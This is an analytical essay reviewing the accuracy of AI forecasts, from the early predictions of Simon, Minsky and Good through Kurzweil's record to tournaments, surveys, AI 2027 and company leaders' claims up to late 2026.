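Herbert Simon, who helped write one of the first AI programs, made the best-known claim, that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do." People usually date this to 1965, when Simon republished it, but Muehlhauser (2016), who tracked down the original sources of many early forecasts for Open Philanthropy, traces it to 1960. That puts the deadline at 1980, and machines still can't do all of that work. Muehlhauser doubts that Simon meant anything like HLMI, because Simon wrote in the same passage that people would keep a comparative advantage in rough manual work and face-to-face services. But people can have a comparative advantage in jobs that machines are also able to do, and Simon plainly thought that machines would be technically capable of all jobs.

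Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. He is better known for a prediction that *Life* magazine attributed to him in 1970, that a machine would have the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying this, and he was probably telling the truth. The same article calls Alan Turing "Ronald," and a researcher who had spent a lot of time with the reporter said many of its quotations were imaginary or out of context.

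I. J. Good, who described the intelligence explosion, changed his predicted date several times. In 1962 he guessed 1978. In 1965 he thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, and by 1970 he expected one around 1994, give or take ten years. His 1962 plan was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, spend many times as much on one with the latent intelligence of a baby, and then educate it. This is a little like the modern scaling view, but nobody had yet built the lizard-level machine that the plan started with.

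Two later forecasts haven't yet reached their end dates. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, argued in his 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity* that improving hardware would lead to greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. He added that he would "be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030." Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, said in a 2011 interview that human-level machine intelligence had a 10% chance of arriving by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050. In 2023, he still gave even odds of it arriving by 2028.

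| Forecast | Deadline | Result | Premise that failed, or what is still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon, 1960: machines can do any human work | 1980 | Failed | That methods for formal puzzles would extend to other work |
| Good, 1965: ultraintelligent machine more likely than not | 2000 | Failed | That a simple general learner was within reach |
| Minsky, 1967: AI "substantially solved" | About 1997 | Failed | That few ideas were missing and computers were nearly fast enough |
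| Attributed to Minsky, 1970: average human intelligence | 1978 | Failed, but he denied it | The article gives no argument for the date |
| Vinge, 1993: greater-than-human intelligence | 2030 | Open | AI better than people across the board |
| Legg, 2011: even odds of human-level AI | 2028 | Open, on course for desk work | Judgment, reliability and physical skill |

Early researchers had programs that could prove theorems and play checkers, and many believed that all thought relied on the same principles as great chess. Their methods worked on carefully simplified problems, but on larger ones the number of possibilities grew too large to search.

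They also badly underestimated the computing power they would need. In 1961 Minsky thought an IBM 704 with more memory might match human intelligence in fairly broad areas, though he doubted it. An IBM 704 did about 12,000 calculations a second, and Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain is about 80 billion times higher.

### Ninety-five predictions

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) looked for patterns in 257 predictions about AI that two researchers had gathered from the literature for the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each to a single year, taking the midpoint of a range or, if the forecaster gave probabilities, the year by which the chance reached 50%. If a forecast covered only partial AI or only superintelligence, he used its date unchanged.

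Armstrong and Sotala expected the forecasts to be poor, because experts tend to do well at tasks where they quickly find out whether they were right, and nobody forecasting human-level AI had ever found out. The data seemed to confirm this, since forecasts often differed by fifty years or more. The most common forecast was that AI was 16 to 25 years away, which accounted for 21 of the 62 expert predictions (34%) and 13 of the 33 non-expert ones (39%). The 15 predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern. They concluded that experts did no better than anyone else, and that current forecasts probably suffered from the same errors as the failed ones.

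The Maes-Garreau law is the idea that people predict exciting technologies for just before their own deaths. Of the 55 predictions for which the forecaster's life expectancy could be estimated, only 12 put AI within five years before or after the forecaster's expected death. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* reports a correlation of −0.017 between forecasters' ages and the number of years they thought AI would take. If people predicted AI for the end of their own lives, older forecasters should have given much shorter waits. The law may still hold for uploading minds into computers, which would save the forecaster from death more directly. Pattie Maes, a computer scientist at MIT, reportedly found this pattern among people who predicted uploading, but nobody kept the data.

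### Problems in the data

The finding about experts came from a misread spreadsheet. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published data had no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded whether a prediction *relied on* expert authority, so an AI researcher who gave an argument could count as a non-expert. Five people, including Good, Moravec and Kurzweil, appeared in both groups. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) had already repeated the conclusion in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*. Sotala (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, accepted the correction and pointed out that Grace could find the error because the data were public.

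Armstrong then grouped the forecasters by occupation. Among people working on AGI, 54% of predictions put it 10 to 25 years away, compared with 47% among futurists, 27% among other AI researchers and 13% among everyone else. The cluster at 10 to 25 years appeared in every group but the last, where half of the predictions were for more than 75 years ahead. Predicted dates therefore varied with the forecaster's background, though the groups were small and the differences don't show which group was more accurate.

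The comparison with failed predictions had a different flaw. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* points out that short forecasts fail first. If three people in 1990 had predicted AI in ten, twenty and fifty years, the first two predictions would have failed by 2012, but the third could not yet have failed. Failed predictions will therefore always look short, whatever people are predicting now, so their resemblance to the full set of predictions isn't evidence that new forecasters are repeating old mistakes.

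AI Impacts also cleaned the collection, removing duplicates, survey summaries and repeated forecasts by the same person, and adding a few missing predictions. The resulting *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* has 65 predictions, down from 95. Predictions made before and after 2000 expected AI to take about the same number of years to arrive, but all six from before 1980 expected it in less than the median of 30 years. That would happen by chance less than 2% of the time.

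Even these 65 predictions were not all independent. Muehlhauser found that about 70% came from the earliest AI scientists, a close circle of futurists who met in the 1990s, or one series of interviews from 2011 and 2012. People who volunteered predictions also gave dates about a decade earlier than similar groups did in surveys, probably because those who expect AI soon have more reason to announce it. AI Impacts' *AI Timelines* suggests that optimists' tendency to enter the field biases expert forecasts by decades.

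### Were early researchers all so confident?

Simon and Minsky were famous, but they weren't typical. In 1972 a poll asked 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI when computers would reach adult human intelligence. According to Muehlhauser, 27% said within 20 years, 32% said 20 to 50 years and 42% said more than 50. (AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* says that almost all of them expected a wait of more than twenty years, which is hard to reconcile with the 27%.)

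*Michie and overoptimism* (Grace, 2015) puts the median forecast in Michie's 1972 poll at fifty years, longer than in almost all later surveys. The poll offered few options, so some people who had 35 years in mind may have chosen 50. Those fifty years ended in 2022, so about three in five of those polled have been wrong. Still, the group as a whole was far less optimistic than surviving quotations from the period suggest.

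Some prominent figures were skeptical. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were a long way off, if they ever came. In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus published a critique of the field's methods. Muehlhauser had expected to dislike it but found it largely correct, and for roughly the right reasons.

After about 1973, few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility, so researchers have not continually predicted it within twenty years. The boom of the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems, programs that imitate a specialist's decisions in one narrow field. The MIRI collection has only three individual forecasts of human-level AI made between 1971 and 1992, two of them by Moravec. AI researchers coined the term "AI winter" in 1984 to warn colleagues about inflated expectations.

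In a companion review, Muehlhauser (2016) finds a weaker version of the complaint more plausible. People with no idea when a technology will arrive may say 10 to 50 years, because anything sooner seems to need a clear plan and anything later seems overconfident. By his rough reading of a chart, the median forecast date had been moving back by about a year every year. That pattern did not hold in the AI Impacts surveys, where the expected wait for HLMI fell from 45 years in 2016 to 24 in 2023, so respondents were not just repeating the same number of years.

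In the same review, Muehlhauser confidently predicted that HLMI would not arrive within ten years. He defined it as AI that could match the median worker in 95% of occupations, at up to 10,000 times the cost. The ten years ended in 2026 without HLMI, as he had predicted.

### Grading Kurzweil

Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) makes well over a hundred dated predictions, while most forecasters make one or two vague ones, so outsiders could check his accuracy. In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), Kurzweil counts 147 predictions for 2009 and grades 115 of them as entirely correct, 12 as essentially correct, 17 as partly correct and 3 as wrong. In an earlier version, reported in IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism*, he counted only 108 predictions and judged 102 of them correct or essentially correct.

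Outside graders were much harsher. For Armstrong (2013), *Assessing Kurzweil*, nine volunteers judged 172 statements about 2009 on a five-point scale from true to false, and a second group graded the same statements independently. Thirty-four volunteers did the same in 2020 for 105 statements about 2019.

| Predictions for | Graders | True or mostly true | False or mostly false |
|---|---|---|---|
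| 2009 | Kurzweil himself | 86% | 2% |
| 2009 | Nine volunteers | 42% | 46% |
| 2009 | Second group of volunteers | 30% | 57% |
| 2019 | 34 volunteers | 24% | 65% |

Much of the gap comes from how the predictions are interpreted. Kurzweil predicted that computers would commonly be embedded in clothing and jewelry, and he counts this as correct because people carried phones in their pockets and pinned iPods to their blouses. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, names imprecise wording as one of the main reasons we can learn so little from old forecasts.

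The low scores don't make Kurzweil a bad forecaster by ordinary standards. Most of his predictions were specific and far from obvious, so random guessing would have scored much lower than 30%. In 1999 he correctly predicted that people would use near-unbreakable encryption while databases recorded nearly everything they did. His worst predictions for 2019 were about virtual reality, including phone calls with three-dimensional images and fully convincing artificial touch. A reader of Armstrong's results noted in 2020 that Kurzweil had done better on software, including speech recognition, translation and the wide use of neural networks.

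Luu, a programmer who graded a list of Kurzweil's predictions on Wikipedia, put their accuracy at 7%. He blames Kurzweil's habit of assuming that growth will speed up. In 2001, for example, Kurzweil wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year, and that within ten years it would be rising by more than a year each year. US life expectancy was actually rising by about 0.2 years a year, and its growth was slowing.

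### What the failures count against

In 1957 Simon predicted that a computer would be the world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. In 1990 Kurzweil expected a computer to beat the champion by 1998, and one did in 1997. Simon had assumed that the methods of his day would improve quickly, while Kurzweil had extrapolated from a measured rise in the ratings of chess programs, so Simon's failure was poor evidence against Kurzweil's forecast.

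A long list of failures is also limited evidence against such forecasts, because until human-level AI exists, a forecast that it will arrive by a given date can be proved wrong but not right. The same is true of any technology that eventually works but takes longer than somebody hoped.

Laplace's rule of succession, a simple way to estimate a chance from a short record, shows how much depends on what one counts as a separate failure. After $n$ failures and no successes, it gives the next attempt a chance of

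$$\frac{1}{n+2}.$$

Based on the 15 failed predictions that Armstrong and Sotala collected, a new twenty-year forecast would have a 1 in 17 chance of being right, or about 6%. But if those 15 forecasters relied on only three premises between them, it makes more sense to count three failures, which raises the chance to 1 in 5, or 20%. Suppose also that AI as capable as today's is five times as likely to exist if human-level AI is within twenty years as if it isn't. That evidence would raise the 6% to 24% and the 20% to 56%.

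The three premises and the factor of five are invented, and the rule is crude. It would give a forecast based on a new premise a 50% chance, which is far too high for something this difficult. But the example shows why fifteen people making the same mistake shouldn't count as fifteen separate reasons for doubt.

The early failures count against forecasts that share their premises. Lack of computing power would have ruined any forecast in 1960, but it is a much weaker objection today. Moravec's and Markram's failures are still a reason to doubt that enough hardware will produce a mind by itself. Kurzweil's record is a reason to doubt forecasts that assume progress will accelerate, unless someone has measured the acceleration, as METR did at Anthropic.

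Simon's mistake is most relevant to forecasts that put TED-AI within months of a superhuman AI researcher, since they assume that skill at AI research will quickly carry over to other work. The assumption is safer now than it was in 1960, because today's systems already do far more kinds of work than the programs of that time. But AI researchers have wrongly relied on it before, so a forecaster who does so now should allow for a longer delay than the theory suggests.

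## How forecasts made since 2020 have turned out

Simon overestimated the machines of 1960, but forecasters since 2020 have more often underestimated AI. This has been especially true in mathematics, where AI reached one milestone 28 years before the date AI researchers had given. People who predicted fast progress have been more accurate about test scores and revenue. But those who promised human-level AI by the end of 2025 were wrong, and the most important forecasts of fast progress can't be checked until 2027 or later.

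### Forecasts that were too slow

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and subject experts made forecasts and tried to persuade each other. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the 38 of 172 questions that now have answers. One question was when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best high-school mathematicians. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance of this happening by 2025, and the experts gave 8.6%. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

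Both groups also underestimated progress on three tests of language models, which cover competition mathematics, exams in many subjects and reading comprehension. Across the four questions, the experts had given what happened an average chance of 24.6%, and the superforecasters 9.7%. The same improvement in language models explains all four results, so they are closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones.

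Both groups expected green hydrogen to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was, so the superforecasters weren't pessimistic about technology in general. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters did no better than mechanically predicting either no change or a continuation of the current trend. The contrast was similar in an earlier tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus, where Open Philanthropy found that participants underestimated progress on AI tests but overestimated growth in computing power and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators.

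The AI Impacts surveys have a more mixed record. In 2016, respondents predicted when AI would be able to do 32 specific tasks. Six years later, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* found it hard to avoid concluding that the predictions were "just right." Respondents had expected AI to write a high-school essay by about 2026, and it was doing so in 2022. But it still couldn't fold laundry or play Angry Birds well, which they had expected it to do before it could write essays.

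They were much further off on mathematics. The 2023 survey put the solution of a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in 2050. In the December 2024 survey, which came after the first reasoning models, the median was about 2054, according to Todd. AI reached the milestone less than two years later. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a Millennium Prize problem about the distribution of prime numbers. Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that Alpöge had found it with the company's model, Claude. The proof was written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

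Members of the LEAP panel came closer, but few of them expected it so soon. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gives a 60% chance that AI will solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance above 81% and another quarter below 30%. An early solution is consistent with a 60% chance by 2040, but at a constant yearly rate that forecast implies only about 6% for the first year. Todd, more bullish than most, had given a 7% chance by the end of 2027. He names Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, as one of the few people who predicted it. Gary Marcus had called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy."

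LEAP's forecasts of test scores went out of date even faster. FrontierMath consists of problems that might take a doctoral student in mathematics several days. The median expert expected AI to score 75% by 2030, and only 23% of experts expected 90% or more. AI had reached 94% by September 2026.

The panel's forecast for LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming tasks, was out of date almost as soon as the survey closed in December 2025. The median expert expected a top score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 then scored 33%, while Todd gives 53% for the end of 2025. According to a reader's comment on the institute's post, the hard set had only 15 problems, so the gap between those two figures could come down to only three of them.

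In spring 2026, the panel's median forecasts for the longest time horizon at 80% success by the end of the year were between 3 and 3.5 hours. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the best figure when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. METR's result of just over 3 hours for the Mythos preview came out before the survey closed.

Todd gives two reasons why his own forecasts were too slow, and they probably apply to other people's too. Progress had sped up in 2024, but early in 2025 nobody knew whether that would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also thought in percentage points, although a rise from 2% to 4% on a hard test can reflect as much improvement as a rise from 10% to 20%.

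### Three accelerated forecasts

In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Daniel Kokotajlo published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year story about AI. He described ever larger models, chatbots that many people would talk to, and AI assistants becoming common in 2026. In *Introducing AI 2027*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander calls the story a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable" history of the four years that followed. That seems fair, though Alexander co-wrote *AI 2027*.

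Some details of Kokotajlo's forecast underestimated AI, and others overestimated it. He expected AI to play the negotiation game Diplomacy as well as human experts in 2025, but Meta's Cicero was competing with strong players by 2022. He expected AI propaganda to become very powerful, but Second Thoughts quotes a member of the *AI 2027* team acknowledging that it "hasn't been as effective as feared."

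Most of the checkable forecasts in Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* concern inputs such as computing power, and these have come true on time or early. In June 2024 he expected the largest computing cluster of about 2026 to have the equivalent of a million H100 chips, and Colossus 2 has the equivalent of 1.5 million. He expected ten million in about 2028, which looks harder to reach because the largest site planned for January of that year would have 3.7 million. His main claim, that models could plausibly do an AI researcher's job by 2027, remains open.

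*AI 2027* contains many more numbers, and its creators have graded it twice. For each measure, they compare the actual change with the predicted change. In the scenario, scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best model reached 74.5%, so the actual gain was about a fifth of the predicted one. OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion a year, above the predicted $18 billion.

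In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimate that overall progress was roughly 65% as fast as the AI 2027 scenario predicted. That figure is an average across categories of prediction. The average across individual predictions is 75%, and the median is 84%. In August, Lifland and colleagues raised the estimate to between 70% and 90%.

Part of that rise may come from a change of method, because the August version left out several older predictions, including those for mid-2025 test scores, which had turned out badly. But the February figure was arguably too low. One of its worst scores was for how much AI speeds up AI research, mainly because the forecasters had since lowered their estimate of the speedup at the start of the scenario. Suppose they had expected the speedup to rise from 10% to 30%, and now think it rose from 3% to 13%. Measured from the original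 10% starting point, that counts as only 3 of the 20 predicted points, although the speedup grew by 10.

The scenario's narrative has been partly accurate. It correctly predicted the automation of coding in early 2026, and it expected Chinese models to be about six months behind, close to one analysis's current estimate of about seven. But China has not merged its AI projects into a national effort, which the scenario expected by mid-2026, and the leading companies' security is worse than predicted. Lifland and colleagues consider their prediction that public concern about AI would rise their largest error, because the survey they chose to measure it has shown no increase.

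If the whole scenario unfolded at 70–90% of its predicted pace, superintelligence would arrive between spring 2028 and early 2029 instead of at the end of 2027. This assumes that the same percentage will hold for the later chapters, in which AI does most of the research and progress becomes many times faster. So far, the scenario has only required existing trends to roughly continue.

### How the AI Futures Project's dates moved

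Newspapers reported in early 2026 that the people behind *AI 2027* had pushed back their forecast by several years. They had moved it back, but by less than the headlines suggested. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* explains that 2027 was their most likely single year, while the new dates were medians. These are the medians for TED-AI, or the nearest thing to it that each of them was forecasting at the time:

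| When | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 (December) | 2050 (July) |
| April 2025, *AI 2027* published | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

In July 2025, Lifland moved his date later after correcting errors in the group's forecasting model and seeing evidence that AI tools could slow developers down. He moved it later again that fall because of early results from the new AI Futures Model. Kokotajlo thought events were running somewhat behind the scenario. Wiblin (2026) describes timelines across the field getting shorter after the first reasoning models and then longer again in the second half of 2025.

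In April 2026, both men moved their dates about 18 months earlier. METR's revised test showed time horizons growing faster, and new models had kept up with the fast trend. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. Kokotajlo and colleagues explain that he also lowered the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, a judgment based on how much Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him rather than on a measurement. In November, the dates moved earlier again because of METR's report on Anthropic, and Lifland and colleagues now think TED-AI could well arrive before 2028.

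These revisions look erratic from month to month, but Kokotajlo's median has stayed between 2027 and the end of 2030 for six years. In November 2020 he was forecasting about ten years ahead, and now he is forecasting one or two. His forecasts therefore don't fit the old complaint that human-level AI is always the same distance away. This doesn't show that he is right, but it means his forecast can be checked sooner than if he had kept pushing the date back. Lifland started with a date much closer to the surveys' dates and has moved most of the way toward Kokotajlo's.

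### What company leaders promised

Elon Musk said in 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025, but it wasn't. In March 2025 Dario Amodei expected AI to be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Claude wrote more than 90% of the code at Amodei's company, Anthropic, in September 2026. That was about a year late, and the forecast was meant to apply well beyond one company.

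AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks both of these as misses. By September it had settled five forecasts and counted only one, the Olympiad gold medal, as correct. The tally is too harsh. One miss is Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 claim that AI would soon outperform radiologists, which has little to do with recent forecasts. Another is Sam Altman's prediction that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025, although he said only that they "may." The site also deliberately collects the loudest predictions, which are probably less accurate than the rest.

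Anthropic expects "powerful AI," comparable to Nobel laureates in most fields, by late 2026 or early 2027, a few months from now. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* restated this forecast in testable terms and gave it about a 6% chance of coming true.

### Which forecasters did best?

Epoch AI reviewed a survey in which 421 people predicted AI progress during 2025. The AI Digest ran the survey and recruited most respondents through its newsletter and X. Half of the respondents expected HLMI by 2030. Their median forecasts of test scores were good. They expected 40% on FrontierMath, and the result was 40.7%. They overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified and underestimated it on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, where they expected 62% and AI scored 82%.

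The respondents did worse on events outside the laboratory. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualized revenue of $16 billion by the end of the year, but it reached $30.4 billion. They also gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. These ranges contained it 87% of the time for SWE-bench Verified but only 58% of the time for revenue. They expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did.

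Epoch AI wrote the review with the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, and the survey's purpose was to track something like the *AI 2027* view of the world. That affected the choice of questions and who answered them. It matters less for the scoring, because outsiders can check most of the results.

Todd's comparison, from October 2026, covers more groups over 18 months. Superforecasters and the general public predicted the slowest progress, while company leaders predicted slightly faster progress than occurred. He suggests that when a company leader said something would happen in six months, it was reasonable to expect it in six to 18 months. Todd has a stake in this too, since he argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030 and writes a newsletter about it. But he says several of his own forecasts were too slow.

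His description of the leaders as only a little too optimistic is generous. A slip from six months to 18 is only a year, but it means the event took three times as long as predicted. At that ratio, something forecast for two years from now would take six. The two groups are also hard to compare directly, because the leaders' predictions were mostly public statements, while the panelists answered set questions.

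Superforecasters may no longer be the group that expects the slowest progress. In LEAP's spring 2026 survey, they expected AI to manage eight-hour software tasks with 80% success in 2028, two years earlier than the date experts gave.

### The scores together

| Forecast | What was expected | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 tournament: Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% chance (superforecasters), 8.6% (experts) | Gold standard in July 2025 | Much too slow |
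| AI Impacts, December 2024: famous open mathematics problem | About 2054 | 2026 | 28 years too slow |
| LEAP, 2025: FrontierMath | 75% by 2030 | 94% by September 2026 | About four years too slow |
| LEAP, late 2025: LiveCodeBench Pro | 14% in 2026 | At least 33% | Much too slow |
| LEAP, spring 2026: time horizon at 80% success | 3 to 3.5 hours by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours by May | Probably too slow |
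| AI Digest survey: revenue of three AI companies, end of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Too slow |
| AI Digest survey: SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% | Slightly too fast |
| Kokotajlo, 2021: AI assistants common by 2026 | The general course of AI since 2021 | Mostly as described | Roughly right |
| Aschenbrenner, 2024: largest cluster in 2026 | 1 million H100 equivalents | 1.5 million | Right |
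| Aschenbrenner, 2024: AI does an AI researcher's job | By 2027 | Not yet | Open |
| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | Its own pace | 70–90% of that pace by August 2026 | Slightly too fast |
| Amodei, 2025: AI writes 90% of code | By September 2025 | At Anthropic, by September 2026 | At least a year late |
| Musk, 2024: AI smarter than any human | By the end of 2025 | No | Failed |
| Anthropic: powerful AI | By early 2027 | Not yet | Open |

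Forecasts of slow progress missed by more than forecasts of fast progress on almost every numerical question. Musk's is the only forecast in the table about human-level AI itself whose outcome is known, and it was wrong.

Outside the tests, revenue grew faster than forecast. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annual revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July. Even *AI 2027* predicted that the largest AI company would have revenue of $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic's was around $65 billion. But Todd thinks his own forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of the year may prove too high.

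Large effects on GDP and employment hadn't appeared by October. Few people had expected them that soon, so their absence is weak evidence for either side. Todd himself had written that most of the economy would probably carry on as normal for a while.

### Why a good score is only partial evidence

Epoch AI checked whether the better short-term forecasters in the AI Digest survey expected human-level AI sooner. Respondents who expected HLMI after 2030 did slightly better on the test-score questions than those who expected it by 2030, but the difference could be due to chance. Similarly, in the 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy on the early questions had almost no correlation with how likely they thought various catastrophes were by 2100.

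This makes sense if people disagree more about what test scores mean than about what the scores will be. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil, who can expect similar test results and still forecast human-level AI many years apart, because Erdil thinks the tests capture less of what work requires. A test result that matches both their forecasts gives neither a reason to change his mind.

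The recent errors also have a common cause. Most of the slow forecasts were made before, or soon after, progress sped up with reasoning models. Someone who correctly bet that the faster trend would last could therefore be right about FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro and time horizons through one good judgment about whether a trend would continue. The forecasts for 2027 depend on AI making the trend steeper and on research skill carrying over to other work.

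How much the results should change someone's forecast depends on the reasons behind it. A researcher who chose a late date for HLMI because original mathematics seemed thirty years away has lost that reason and should choose an earlier one. Progress in mathematics is a much weaker reason to revise a late date that depends on robots, or on judgment that nobody can easily check.

The tournament's next group of questions comes due in 2030, and one of them concerns human-level AI much more directly. The question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. In 2022 the experts gave this a 9% chance, and the superforecasters 1%.
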